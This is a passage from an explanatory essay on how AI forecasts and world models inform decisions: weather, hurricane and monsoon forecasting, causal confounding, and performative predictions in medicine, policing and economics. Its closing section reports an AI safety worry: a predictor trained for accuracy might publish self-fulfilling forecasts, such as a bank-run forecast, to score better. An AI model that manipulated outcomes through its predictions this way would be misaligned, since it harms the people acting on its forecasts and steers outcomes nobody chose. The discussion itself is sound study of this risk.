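But the insurer's method doesn't show when conditions have stopped being similar to past ones. Progress in AI may be an example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the year ended. These failures may all stem from the same mistake, which would make them weaker evidence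 against forecasting than the same number of independent errors. Worden's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts about unprecedented conditions, but not to reject social forecasts in general.

### When a forecast is worth having

The evidence now justifies consulting a model on a question that will have a clear answer within a few months, if there is public evidence about it and a record of similar cases. This is partly because models are cheaper and faster than experts. Hindustan Times reports that superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A slightly less accurate forecast is still useful when nobody would hire experts to answer the question. If an active prediction market already covers the question, its price is free to check and, judging by ForecastBench results, more accurate than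 most models.

There is little evidence on how accurately AI models forecast several years ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and most ForecastBench questions with known answers had short horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage at longer horizons, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. FutureSearch's list of obstacles to halving respiratory infections could help someone think about the project, but there is no track record to show whether its estimate of 7 percent is more accurate than 3 or 15 percent. Models have also done worse on "if" questions, which are often the ones a decision depends on.

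Forecasts of life outcomes are more useful for groups than for individuals. A city with a reliable forecast that 5 percent of 10,000 tenant families will be evicted can budget for about 500 cases. But the Fragile Families results give the city little reason to trust a model to predict which families those will be.

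## How a prediction becomes a decision

A city that expects 500 evictions next year still has to choose between a rent fund, free legal help and doing nothing, and the forecast doesn't rank these options. Even with a perfectly accurate prediction, people have to list the options, judge how much each outcome matters, decide how high a risk must be before they act, and take responsibility for the result.

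### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a warehouse owner can put up flood boards at a cost of 2 (in thousands of dollars). If the river floods while the boards are in storage, the owner loses 20, and the boards would have prevented all of that loss. With a flood probability of p, the expected loss without boards is 20p, so putting them up is cheaper on average when

20 × p > 2, or p > 2/20 = 0.1

Forecasters call this the *cost-loss rule*, which is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If the boards stopped only half the damage, the threshold would be 2/10, or 0.2.

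Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.08, but floods follow such conditions 15 percent of the time. The owner leaves the boards in storage and has an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, when protection would have cost 2. If the model gives 0.4 and the true frequency is 0.7, the error is much larger but does no harm, because the owner puts up the boards either way. An average measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, doesn't show whether a model's errors fall near its user's threshold.

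The rule also lets the owner calculate what a forecast is worth. Suppose the river floods in 15 percent of seasons, and a forecast can divide the seasons into two equal groups with flood risks of 25 and 5 percent. Without the forecast, the owner protects the warehouse every season and pays 2. With it, the owner pays 2 in the riskier half of seasons and accepts an expected loss of 1 in the others, for an average of 1.5, so the forecast is worth 0.5 per season. But if the forecaster announces only the more likely outcome, the forecaster will say "no flood" every season, because the risk never reaches 50 percent. An owner who follows that advice never protects the warehouse and loses 3 per season on average, which is worse than having no forecast.

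Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. When users' circumstances differ and the forecaster doesn't know them, a well-calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message based on it. A farmer with a secure job in town may plant despite a 30 percent chance that the first rains won't last, while a farmer who would lose everything may wait. The simple rule counts only average costs, so it leaves out the second farmer's aversion to risk. If a loss of 20 would ruin someone, they have good reason to act at a probability below 0.1.

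### Observation and intervention

The warehouse owner knew what the boards would do, but decision-makers often hope to learn the effect of an action from past records. This raises the same problem as the records of road closures during fires. Suppose a river agency wants to use records of 200 storms to learn whether temporary barriers keep towns dry.

| Type of storm | Floods with barriers | Floods without barriers |
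|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All storms | 41 of 100 (41%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Barriers reduced flooding in both types of storm, but the totals make them look harmful, because crews put them up mostly before severe storms. The type of storm is a *confounder*: it influences both the action and the outcome. To estimate the effect of the action, the agency has to give each type of storm the same weight with and without barriers:

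P(flood | do(barriers)) = Σ P(flood | barriers, storm type) × P(storm type)

The notation "do" means the agency puts up barriers however severe the storm is. Half the storms were severe, so the result is 27.5 percent with barriers (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5) and 45 percent without them (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10).

The model's prediction of a 41 percent risk when barriers are present is the right figure for an insurer who knows only that barriers are going up and nothing else about the storm, but the wrong one for an agency deciding whether to put them up. The correction depends on someone having recorded the type of storm. If the crews judged the danger by looking at the river and wrote nothing down, more records of the same kind won't help, but a trial that assigned barriers at random would.

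The same problem arises in policy. Cities hire police when crime is rising, and central banks cut interest rates when they fear a recession. A model trained on such records may predict that hiring police raises crime and that cutting rates causes recessions. A language model's training data also includes economists' warnings about this error, so the model may avoid it, but whether its answer is right then depends on which studies it draws on and whether they apply to the new case.

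*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects papers and news about a problem, then creates AI agents for the main stakeholders, who argue until they reach a decision. Other agents play experts and estimate the decision's effects over a set period, such as five years, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round. Zeng and colleagues tried the system on the dispute over nitrogen pollution in the Netherlands. It produced two possible paths from 2026 to 2041. Public acceptance of the policies was low in both, but the degree of ecological recovery differed depending on how well the country monitors nitrogen.

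The system records its evidence and reasoning, so a reader can look for places where it has treated a correlation as a causal effect. Its evaluation measured the paths' logical coherence and quality, but a coherent path can still contain that error. The paths may help officials find risks they had overlooked, but there is no basis yet for using probabilities from them in the cost-loss rule.

### Learned weather models

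Weather forecasting avoids most of this problem because flood boards don't change the rain. The owner needs only a forecast of the rain and can work out the effect of the boards separately. Learned weather models are only borderline world models, but they are the best-documented case of learned predictions being used in practical decisions, because weather services check their forecasts against the actual weather every day.

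A conventional weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model uses a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, then repeats the step from each predicted state to produce a rollout. It usually learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note that learned models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas conventional ones need a supercomputer. Most learned models still depend on a conventional system to estimate the starting state.

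The training objective affects what the forecast means. Many models learn by minimising the squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 42 °C, with equal probability, and the local record is 40. The best forecast by this measure is 39, so the model predicts no record despite a 50 percent chance of one. An *ensemble* is a set of many rollouts, each representing one possible future. If half of them pass 40 °C, the estimated chance of a record is 50 percent, which the user can compare with a threshold.

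The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. During the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted storms' tracks better than the physics-based model did but showed essentially no skill in predicting their intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A town choosing shelters needs to know both where the storm will go and how hard the wind will blow.

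### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its real-time work for the first time in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models available to forecasters. In the Atlantic, the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted tracks slightly better than the official forecast 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the ensemble average did especially well 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasts beat nearly all the other models on track, and were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. By early September 2026, DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both regions, as Local 10 reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

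These comparisons don't show how much the AI models improved the official forecasts. In 2025, errors in the Center's eastern Pacific track forecasts were 15 to 30 percent below their five-year average, but the forecasters also had other models, and storms are easier to predict in some seasons than in others. No one knows what the same forecasters would have predicted that year without AI.

A forecast also has to arrive before the decision. The Center publishes three hours after the start of each forecasting cycle, but the main US global model takes about four, so forecasters use that model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. Some AI systems were not reliably available in time during 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues also value consistency from one forecast to the next, because people find it hard to plan around a predicted landfall that keeps moving.

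Both human forecasters and models did well on Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, show that four days before landfall the official forecast had the storm crossing western Jamaica, with an error of only 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's track forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones or slightly better. One storm is weak evidence, though, and the Center's average error for five-day forecasts in the Atlantic that year was 162 nautical miles.

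### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area. The date matters because seeds sown after the first rain can die if a long dry spell follows. Aitken and colleagues therefore defined the start as the first wet spell not soon followed by a damaging dry spell.

A forecast is useful to farmers only if it improves on what they already know. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. But by 26 June farmers know whether it has started, and if it hasn't, the probability rises to 42 percent. The raw probabilities from one of the AI models, Google's NGCM, were overconfident and did not improve on these updated historical probabilities. The final system combined NGCM and ECMWF's AIFS with the updated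 probabilities, giving the AI models less weight for later weeks. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, its Brier score one week ahead was about 15 percent better than that of the updated probabilities alone, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 it also correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's progress.

The Indian government's Press Information Bureau reports that 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. This suggests that the messages influenced choices, but farmers' own accounts are weak evidence of what they would have done without the messages. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* offers some support from an earlier study, in which researchers shared a local forecast with about 250 villages. Farmers there had often waited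 for the rain to reach them before acting, when it can be too late to change crops.

Neither figure shows whether the farmers ended up better off. Aitken and colleagues argue that a single season's harvest can't settle that question, because a farmer who buys drought-resistant seed may harvest less in a wet year and still have made a sensible choice. They prefer to measure whether forecasts change decisions. Their argument holds only if farmers understand the probabilities correctly. A farmer who reads "30 percent" as "it won't happen" and changes a decision would also count as a success in the survey.

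### Weather without precedent

Protection matters most in the worst weather, for which a learned model has the fewest examples. The equations in a physics-based model apply to a heatwave of any strength, but the patterns a neural network learns may not hold beyond its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on almost 250,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. (One heatwave can break records at many places and times.) On these records, ECMWF's physics-based model HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every forecast length, although most of the AI models were better on ordinary days. The further a temperature or wind speed went past the old record, the more the AI forecasts underestimated how extreme it was.

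This comparison covers only occasions when a record occurred, so it doesn't penalise a model for predicting records that never came. To address this, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues also checked occasions when a model predicted a record, and HRES still performed better. But in a later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, the same Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking changes with the scoring method. HRES predicted more heat records than occurred, and the AI models predicted far fewer.

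The table below applies the cost-loss rule to Biegert and colleagues' counts, which combine forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead. The first two columns come from those counts. The last two assume that someone pays for protection at every warning and loses 20 for each record the model misses.

| Model | Warnings per 100 heat records | Records missed | Total cost if protection costs 2 | Total cost if protection costs 8 |
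|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 152 | 47 | 1,242 | 2,155 |
| Aurora | 38 | 73 | 1,539 | 1,767 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 70 | 1,518 | 1,878 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 82 | 1,706 | 1,925 |
| Never protect | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When protection is cheap, HRES is the best guide because it misses the fewest records. When protection costs 8, Aurora is the best guide, and HRES gives so many false alarms that following it is worse than ignoring the forecast. A hospital that only has to call in extra staff could therefore reasonably choose a different model from a factory that has to shut down.

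Both groups of models here give single forecasts. Wessel and colleagues object that it is unfair to compare a model that predicts an average with one that predicts a single possible future, so they compared ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2. Records also occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted three days ahead. If that ratio applied to a forecast of 8 percent, the real risk would be about 12 percent, enough to cross the warehouse owner's threshold. A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records hotter than every physics-based run to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

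*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for AI ensembles on heat and cold. For wind, the advantage shrank for longer forecasts and for records broken by a wide margin. The paper also shows that rankings of single forecasts can reverse when researchers check them against a different reconstruction of the same weather. The evidence for ensembles comes mainly from one year. It is strong enough to reject the claim that learned models can't predict unprecedented heat, but not strong enough to justify relying on them alone for storms.

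### Advice, defaults and automatic action

A prediction can inform a decision as *advice*, which has no effect until someone acts on it. Hurricane forecasters use AI models this way. John Cangialosi of the National Hurricane Center told CNN (2025) that AI has errors "just like every other approach". His colleagues can compare the storm track from DeepMind's model with those from other models before they publish their own forecast, and local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

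With a *default*, the system's recommendation takes effect unless someone stops it. A flood gate might close whenever the predicted probability of flooding is above 10 percent, unless the duty officer cancels the closure within 15 minutes. With *automatic action*, the gate closes and nobody has a chance to intervene. Self-driving cars make most of their movements this way because a person could not approve each one in time.

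The three forms differ most when the duty officer is busy or asleep. Suppose closing the gate causes a loss of 2, a flood through the open gate causes a loss of 20, and the true risk of a flood is 15 percent. If the officer misses the alert, the expected loss is 3 when the system only advises and 2 when the gate closes by default. If the true risk is 5 percent and the model has overestimated it, the expected loss is 1 when the system only advises and still 2 with the default. A default is therefore a good choice where failing to act does more harm than acting needlessly and the model's probabilities are reliable near the threshold. People also tend to leave defaults in place, so even an officer who is awake may do little to catch the model's errors.

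The form of influence also affects who answers for a mistake. In their Stanford policy brief, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital logistics system that blocks access to critical equipment. They suggest asking whether the hospital used the system outside its tested conditions, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the manufacturer chose sensors that the model couldn't handle. An operator who has a cancel button but doesn't know why the gate is closing has formal responsibility but little control. In the Stanford HAI interview, Russell Wald, who co-wrote the brief, wants testing to become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical decisions or physical action.

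### Who sets the options and the objective

A correct prediction can support opposite decisions. Suppose a model accurately predicts the results of three responses to a flood.

| Response | Property damage | People who lose their homes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the business district | $40 million | 3,000 |
| Protect the riverside estate | $90 million | 200 |
| Flood farmland upstream | $60 million | 100 |

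The planner recommends protecting the business district if the objective is to minimise property damage, and flooding the farmland if the objective is to keep people in their homes. The first option saves $20 million but leaves 2,900 more people homeless, a saving of about $6,900 per additional person made homeless. This trade-off is easy to miss because "minimise damage" sounds like a technical setting.

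Leaving out an option can have as much effect as changing the objective. If the agency that prepares the list omits the farmland, perhaps because its owners are influential, the city sees only the first two responses. Protecting homes then appears to cost an extra $50 million for 2,800 people, or about $17,900 per person, which makes choosing the business district look more reasonable. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the omission, because both remaining predictions are correct.

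Some of these choices are made within the model or its evaluation. One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues tested can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A weather service that selected its model by this score would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, that false alarms are worse than misses. In the Dutch nitrogen study, the program identified the stakeholders and could choose the experts, so it influenced whose options entered the analysis. The monsoon project left more of the decision to the users. Its designers chose which event to predict, but they sent probabilities and let each farmer decide how much risk to take.

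### Emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues expect world models to help cities prepare for emergencies by showing how one failure leads to others. A city could use such a model to compare responses before a crisis, while it still has time to check whether its list of options is complete.

During a crisis, waiting brings better information but leaves fewer options. Suppose a port can move all its goods to high ground at a cost of 2 and would lose 20 if a flood reached them, and the probability of a flood is 15 percent. If the port waits a day, it will know for certain whether the flood is coming but will have time to move only half the goods. Waiting costs nothing if no flood comes and 1 + 10 = 11 if one does, so its expected cost is 0.15 × 11 = 1.65. That is less than the 2 it would cost to move everything now, so the port should wait. If it could move only a quarter of the goods tomorrow,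 the expected cost of waiting would be 0.15 × 15.5 = 2.33, and it should move everything today.

The most important forecast is the one available at the last moment when a plan can still work. In the Atlantic in 2025, official storm track forecasts had an average error of 20 nautical miles 12 hours ahead, about an eighth of the error five days ahead. A town that needs three days to evacuate can't wait for the 12-hour forecast. A world model that helped the town evacuate faster could be more useful than one that predicted the storm slightly better.

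### Military decision support

Armed forces could use world models to rehearse missions, plan supply routes and explore how an opponent might respond. Zhang and colleagues think this could particularly help countries with little combat experience, which could test their plans under unfamiliar conditions. But they warn that simulations may make uncertain forecasts look more precise than they are, and a weapon or plan look readier than it is.

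Suppose a supply mission succeeds in 920 of 1,000 simulated runs. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 90 to 94 percent, but it covers only random variation between runs. If every run assumed that satellite navigation would work, the interval leaves out the risk of jamming. Suppose the enemy has a 30 percent chance of jamming the signal, which would cut the mission's chance of success to 40 percent. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 40, or about 76 percent. A commander who requires 90 percent would approve the mission based on the simulated 92 percent but reject it once the risk of jamming was included.

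This error is harder to avoid in war than in weather forecasting, because an opponent can look for weaknesses in a prediction and exploit them. An opponent who discovers that a force has trained only with working navigation has a reason to jam it, which makes the untested condition more likely. Zhang and colleagues mention deception and interference with sensors as the conditions under which readiness is most likely to be false. An attacker could also corrupt the model's representation of its surroundings, causing an automatic system to move or fire in response to a situation that doesn't exist.

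How a model influences decisions can also raise the risk of escalation. One side might use its model for advice, with an officer approving each move, while the other lets its drones respond automatically. Each keeps its arrangements secret, so neither knows how quickly the other will react or whether a person ordered a particular move. Zhang and colleagues fear that such differences could lead two sides to misread each other in a crisis. The simulated crisis games described earlier can't show how likely this is, but it could happen even if both models predict correctly. For example, a drone might correctly predict that an approaching aircraft will cross a boundary, then turn to meet it, and the pilot could mistake the turn for an attack that someone had ordered.

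## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is *performative* if people act on it and so change the outcome it predicts. The rain in the flood examples would have fallen whether or not anyone had forecast it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, notes that icebergs also don't respond to a captain's warning, but a financial market responds to a forecaster whom traders trust. Drivers, voters and doctors react to forecasts too. Social world models often face the problem of performative predictions. Models of the physical world face it only where people control part of what the model predicts, such as the traffic on a road.

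### Forecasts that survive publication

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. A prediction can also defeat itself. If a radio station warns of a jam on the bridge, drivers take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can still exist.

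Simon considered an election in which a pollster publishes a candidate's expected vote share, and some voters then switch to the likely winner while others switch to the likely loser. The pollster needs a number that will be right after voters have reacted to it. A forecast of 0 percent can't be too high, and a forecast of 100 percent can't be too low. If the result changes without jumps as the published number rises from 0 to 100, some published number must equal the result it produces. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*.

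The proof requires that the outcome stay within fixed limits and that the reaction to a forecast have no sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often break the second condition by giving extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a threshold. Suppose a student has a 45 percent chance of graduating without help and a 60 percent chance with it, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 50 percent. Any forecast below 50 percent is then too low because the student gets help, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high because the student doesn't.

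Randomizing the forecasts partly solves this problem. If the school's model forecasts 49 percent for a random 31 percent of such students and 50 percent for the rest, the average forecast and the graduation rate are both about 49.7 percent. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn from data to make forecasts that are calibrated in this average sense, however people react, as long as the outcome is bounded. The forecasts are still misleading for individuals, because 60 percent of the students given the lower forecast graduate, compared with 45 percent of the others.

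### Finding the fixed point by updating

Suppose congestion on a motorway reaches 80, on a scale from 0 to 100, if nobody changes route. Drivers see a forecast f on their phones and some of them stay away, so

actual congestion = 80 − 0.5f

The self-consistent forecast solves f = 80 − 0.5f, which gives 53.3. The app's developers don't know the formula, so each day they publish the congestion they measured the day before. Starting from a forecast of 40, they measure 60, then 50, 55, 52.5 and 53.75, each half as far from 53.3 as the number before it.

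If drivers react three times as strongly, actual congestion is 80 − 1.5f, and the only correct forecast is the fixed point, 32. Starting from a forecast of 40, the updates give 20, 50, 5 and 72.5, because each one makes the error one and a half times as large. After that, the road is empty one day and at 80 the next, indefinitely, so the forecasts never reach 32.

Smaller updates would bring the developers to 32, where the forecast matches the measurement. If they move the forecast only 40 percent of the way towards each new measurement, they go straight from 40 to 32, and any step below 80 percent gets there eventually. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar technique for learned models, in which a penalty slows retraining and prevents large jumps between versions.

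### Retraining a model on its own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning from a single number to a whole model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

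A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The forecast of 53.3 is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is the least it curves upwards, and its smoothness, β, limits how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. For a squared error on a single number, γ/β is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 in the first motorway example and 1.5 in the second, so the theorem guarantees convergence only in the first.

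Stable and optimal models can differ, as a bank's predictions of late payment illustrate. Suppose 70 percent of risky customers and 30 percent of safe ones pay late when the bank charges everyone the same interest rate. The bank charges a higher interest rate when it predicts a higher chance of late payment, which makes late payment more likely. If it predicts that 50 + t percent of risky customers and 50 − t percent of safe ones will pay late, then 70 + 0.2t percent and 30 − 0.2t percent actually do. Repeated retraining moves the prediction for risky customers from 70 to 74 to 74.8 and eventually to 75 percent, where it is stable and exactly right.

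| Prediction for risky customers | Share who pay late | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal prediction minimizes only the bank's loss. It is too high, but it has the lower error because it pushes customers towards a more predictable outcome. Customers would be better off with lower predictions.

The difference is small in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it must be small when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example where the difference is as large as possible, because methods that search for stable models end at the model with the highest performative risk.

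The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. But drivers may stop trusting an app that has misled them for a week, which would change the sensitivity during retraining. Developers usually can't measure the sensitivity before people start using the model.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in policy models in 1976. Economists had estimated from past data how households and firms behave, then used the estimates to compare new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so the estimates may no longer hold when the policy changes.

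Suppose unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

and everyone in the historical data expected inflation of 2 percent. In years when it was 4 percent, unemployment was also 4 percent. A model fitted to those years implies that the government can keep unemployment at 4 percent by keeping inflation at 4. Once people expect inflation of 4 percent, however, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country has higher inflation with nothing to show for it.

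Better records of those years would not have corrected this error, because people's expectations never varied during that time. Economists who accept the critique try to model what people want and know, and use that to derive how they would behave under each policy. Simulated people could in principle do something similar, since a language model can reason about a rule that nobody has lived under. But interviews recorded under today's tax system are evidence about life under that system, and not necessarily under a different one.

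Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, accept that people can destroy the regularities researchers observe in their behavior by reflecting on their situation. They also point to the 19th-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who found that populations had stable rates of births, marriages and crimes even though individuals were unpredictable. Lucas's argument gives a reason to doubt such regularities when a policy changes people's reasons for behaving as they did, but it doesn't rule them out.

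### Medical models that stay accurate while patients die

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by its *discrimination*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who survives above one who dies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a model can harm patients while its discrimination stays the same or improves.

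In their hypothetical case, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. The table adds invented numbers for two groups of equal size.

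| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 die, yet the model looks better than before. A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model still predicts 50 percent survival for this group and only 30 percent survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new prediction will be 30 percent, and the model will be calibrated again and also performatively stable.

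*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, and a model predicts 9 percent for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Those patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model then predicts 0 percent for this group. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's data can't show that it would now save some patients like them.

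A useful model can look worse for the opposite reason. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and drugs in time, the pressure doesn't fall, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off.

A change in discrimination therefore means different things in different hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the cases for a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one:

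| Earlier practice | Patients treated under the model | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has made no difference to patients, because doctors either treated everyone as before or changed only treatments that had no effect.

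These results come from proofs and simulations with one yes-or-no fact about each patient. They show that good accuracy after deployment can't rule out harm, but not how often hospitals cause harm this way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that such a prediction does damage even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient would have died on ECMO anyway, doctors who withhold it still can't learn from the death whether they were right to do so.

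The most direct remedy is a trial that gives the model to some hospitals or wards at random and compares how many patients survive. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. As an alternative, they describe a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. It would have shown the cancer hospital which patients radiotherapy helps, but it needs data from earlier trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

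### Police records and epidemic projections

Crime forecasts can produce feedback in either direction. Perdomo and colleagues mention that these forecasts influence where police patrol, and the patrols may deter crime. If they do, the forecast looks too high, as the sepsis warning did. But police mostly discover some offences themselves, such as drug possession, so extra patrols can also raise the amount of crime recorded.

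Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, but past records put 60 percent of them in the first. Based on those records, a city with ten patrols sends six to the first district and four to the second. Each patrol discovers five offences a month, so the new records show 30 and 20, again a split of 60 to 40. A forecast based on the records is right every month, but it would have been equally right if they had started at 90 to 10, or any other split, because the city would have divided its patrols in the same ratio. The forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence about where the offences are.

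Dividing the discoveries by the number of patrols would correct the error here, since both districts yield five per patrol. The correction fails if the city sends all ten patrols to the district with the higher forecast, because the city then has no data from the other. This loop affects victims' reports of burglaries less, since they depend less on where police patrol.

Disputes over epidemic projections are usually about whether a projection that didn't come true was wrong. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public tried to slow the spread. The projection helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown a week later, and the first wave killed far fewer people. Critics took the difference as proof that the model's estimate was too high.

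But the figure was conditional on nobody reacting, and people did react, so the actual death toll doesn't test it directly. For the same reason, the model's defenders can't count the lower toll as a success. Fewer people would have died than projected if the model was correct and the measures worked, but also if the projection was too high and the measures did nothing. Projections for the measures a government actually takes are easier to check, and so are a model's assumptions, such as the share of infected people who die.

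### Whether accuracy rewards influence

In the medical examples, people caused the harm by acting on predictions, and the models had no stake in the result. Some AI safety researchers worry that training a system for accuracy could lead it to favour predictions that make themselves true. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) explores this worry through a story about a prediction machine.

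Merton's bank shows how the incentive arises. Suppose that if the public forecast is a 10 percent chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10 percent. If the forecast is 95 percent, they panic and the chance is 95 percent. Both forecasts are calibrated. The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast p is p(1 − p), where lower is better, so the 10 percent forecast scores 0.09 and the 95 percent forecast scores 0.0475. A system that picked the forecast that would score best after publication would therefore publish the 95 percent forecast and cause a bank run.

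*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a model forecasts a stock market decline and investors cause it by selling in response. The paper warns that any system that chooses its outputs for their effect on the world may steer towards outcomes that nobody asked for. If people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, the paper argues, that would only favour forecasts that look good to their readers. People may also help bring about a bad outcome when doing so is in their own interest. Each depositor who believes the bank is failing does best to withdraw, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

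How likely a model is to learn to influence outcomes through its predictions depends on its training. A model that learns only from historical data gets no reward for influence, because its predictions could not have affected those outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) argues that such a model may never learn to take its own effects into account. It makes a similar argument about ordinary retraining, which finds fixed points without rewarding the model for changing outcomes. It considers both kinds of system probably safer than ones that minimise performative risk. The backtests that developers use for AI forecasters don't reward influence either, but rewarding accuracy on live questions would do so if the forecasts were influential enough to change the outcome.

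A system without that incentive can still arrive at a harmful fixed point. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a machine the same question. Each answer accounts for the effect of the previous one, and the operators stop when the answer no longer changes. For the bank, the result could depend on whether the first answer was alarming enough to start a panic. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, unlike in a case where an owner picks the forecast for its effect.

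### Scoring predictions that nobody reads
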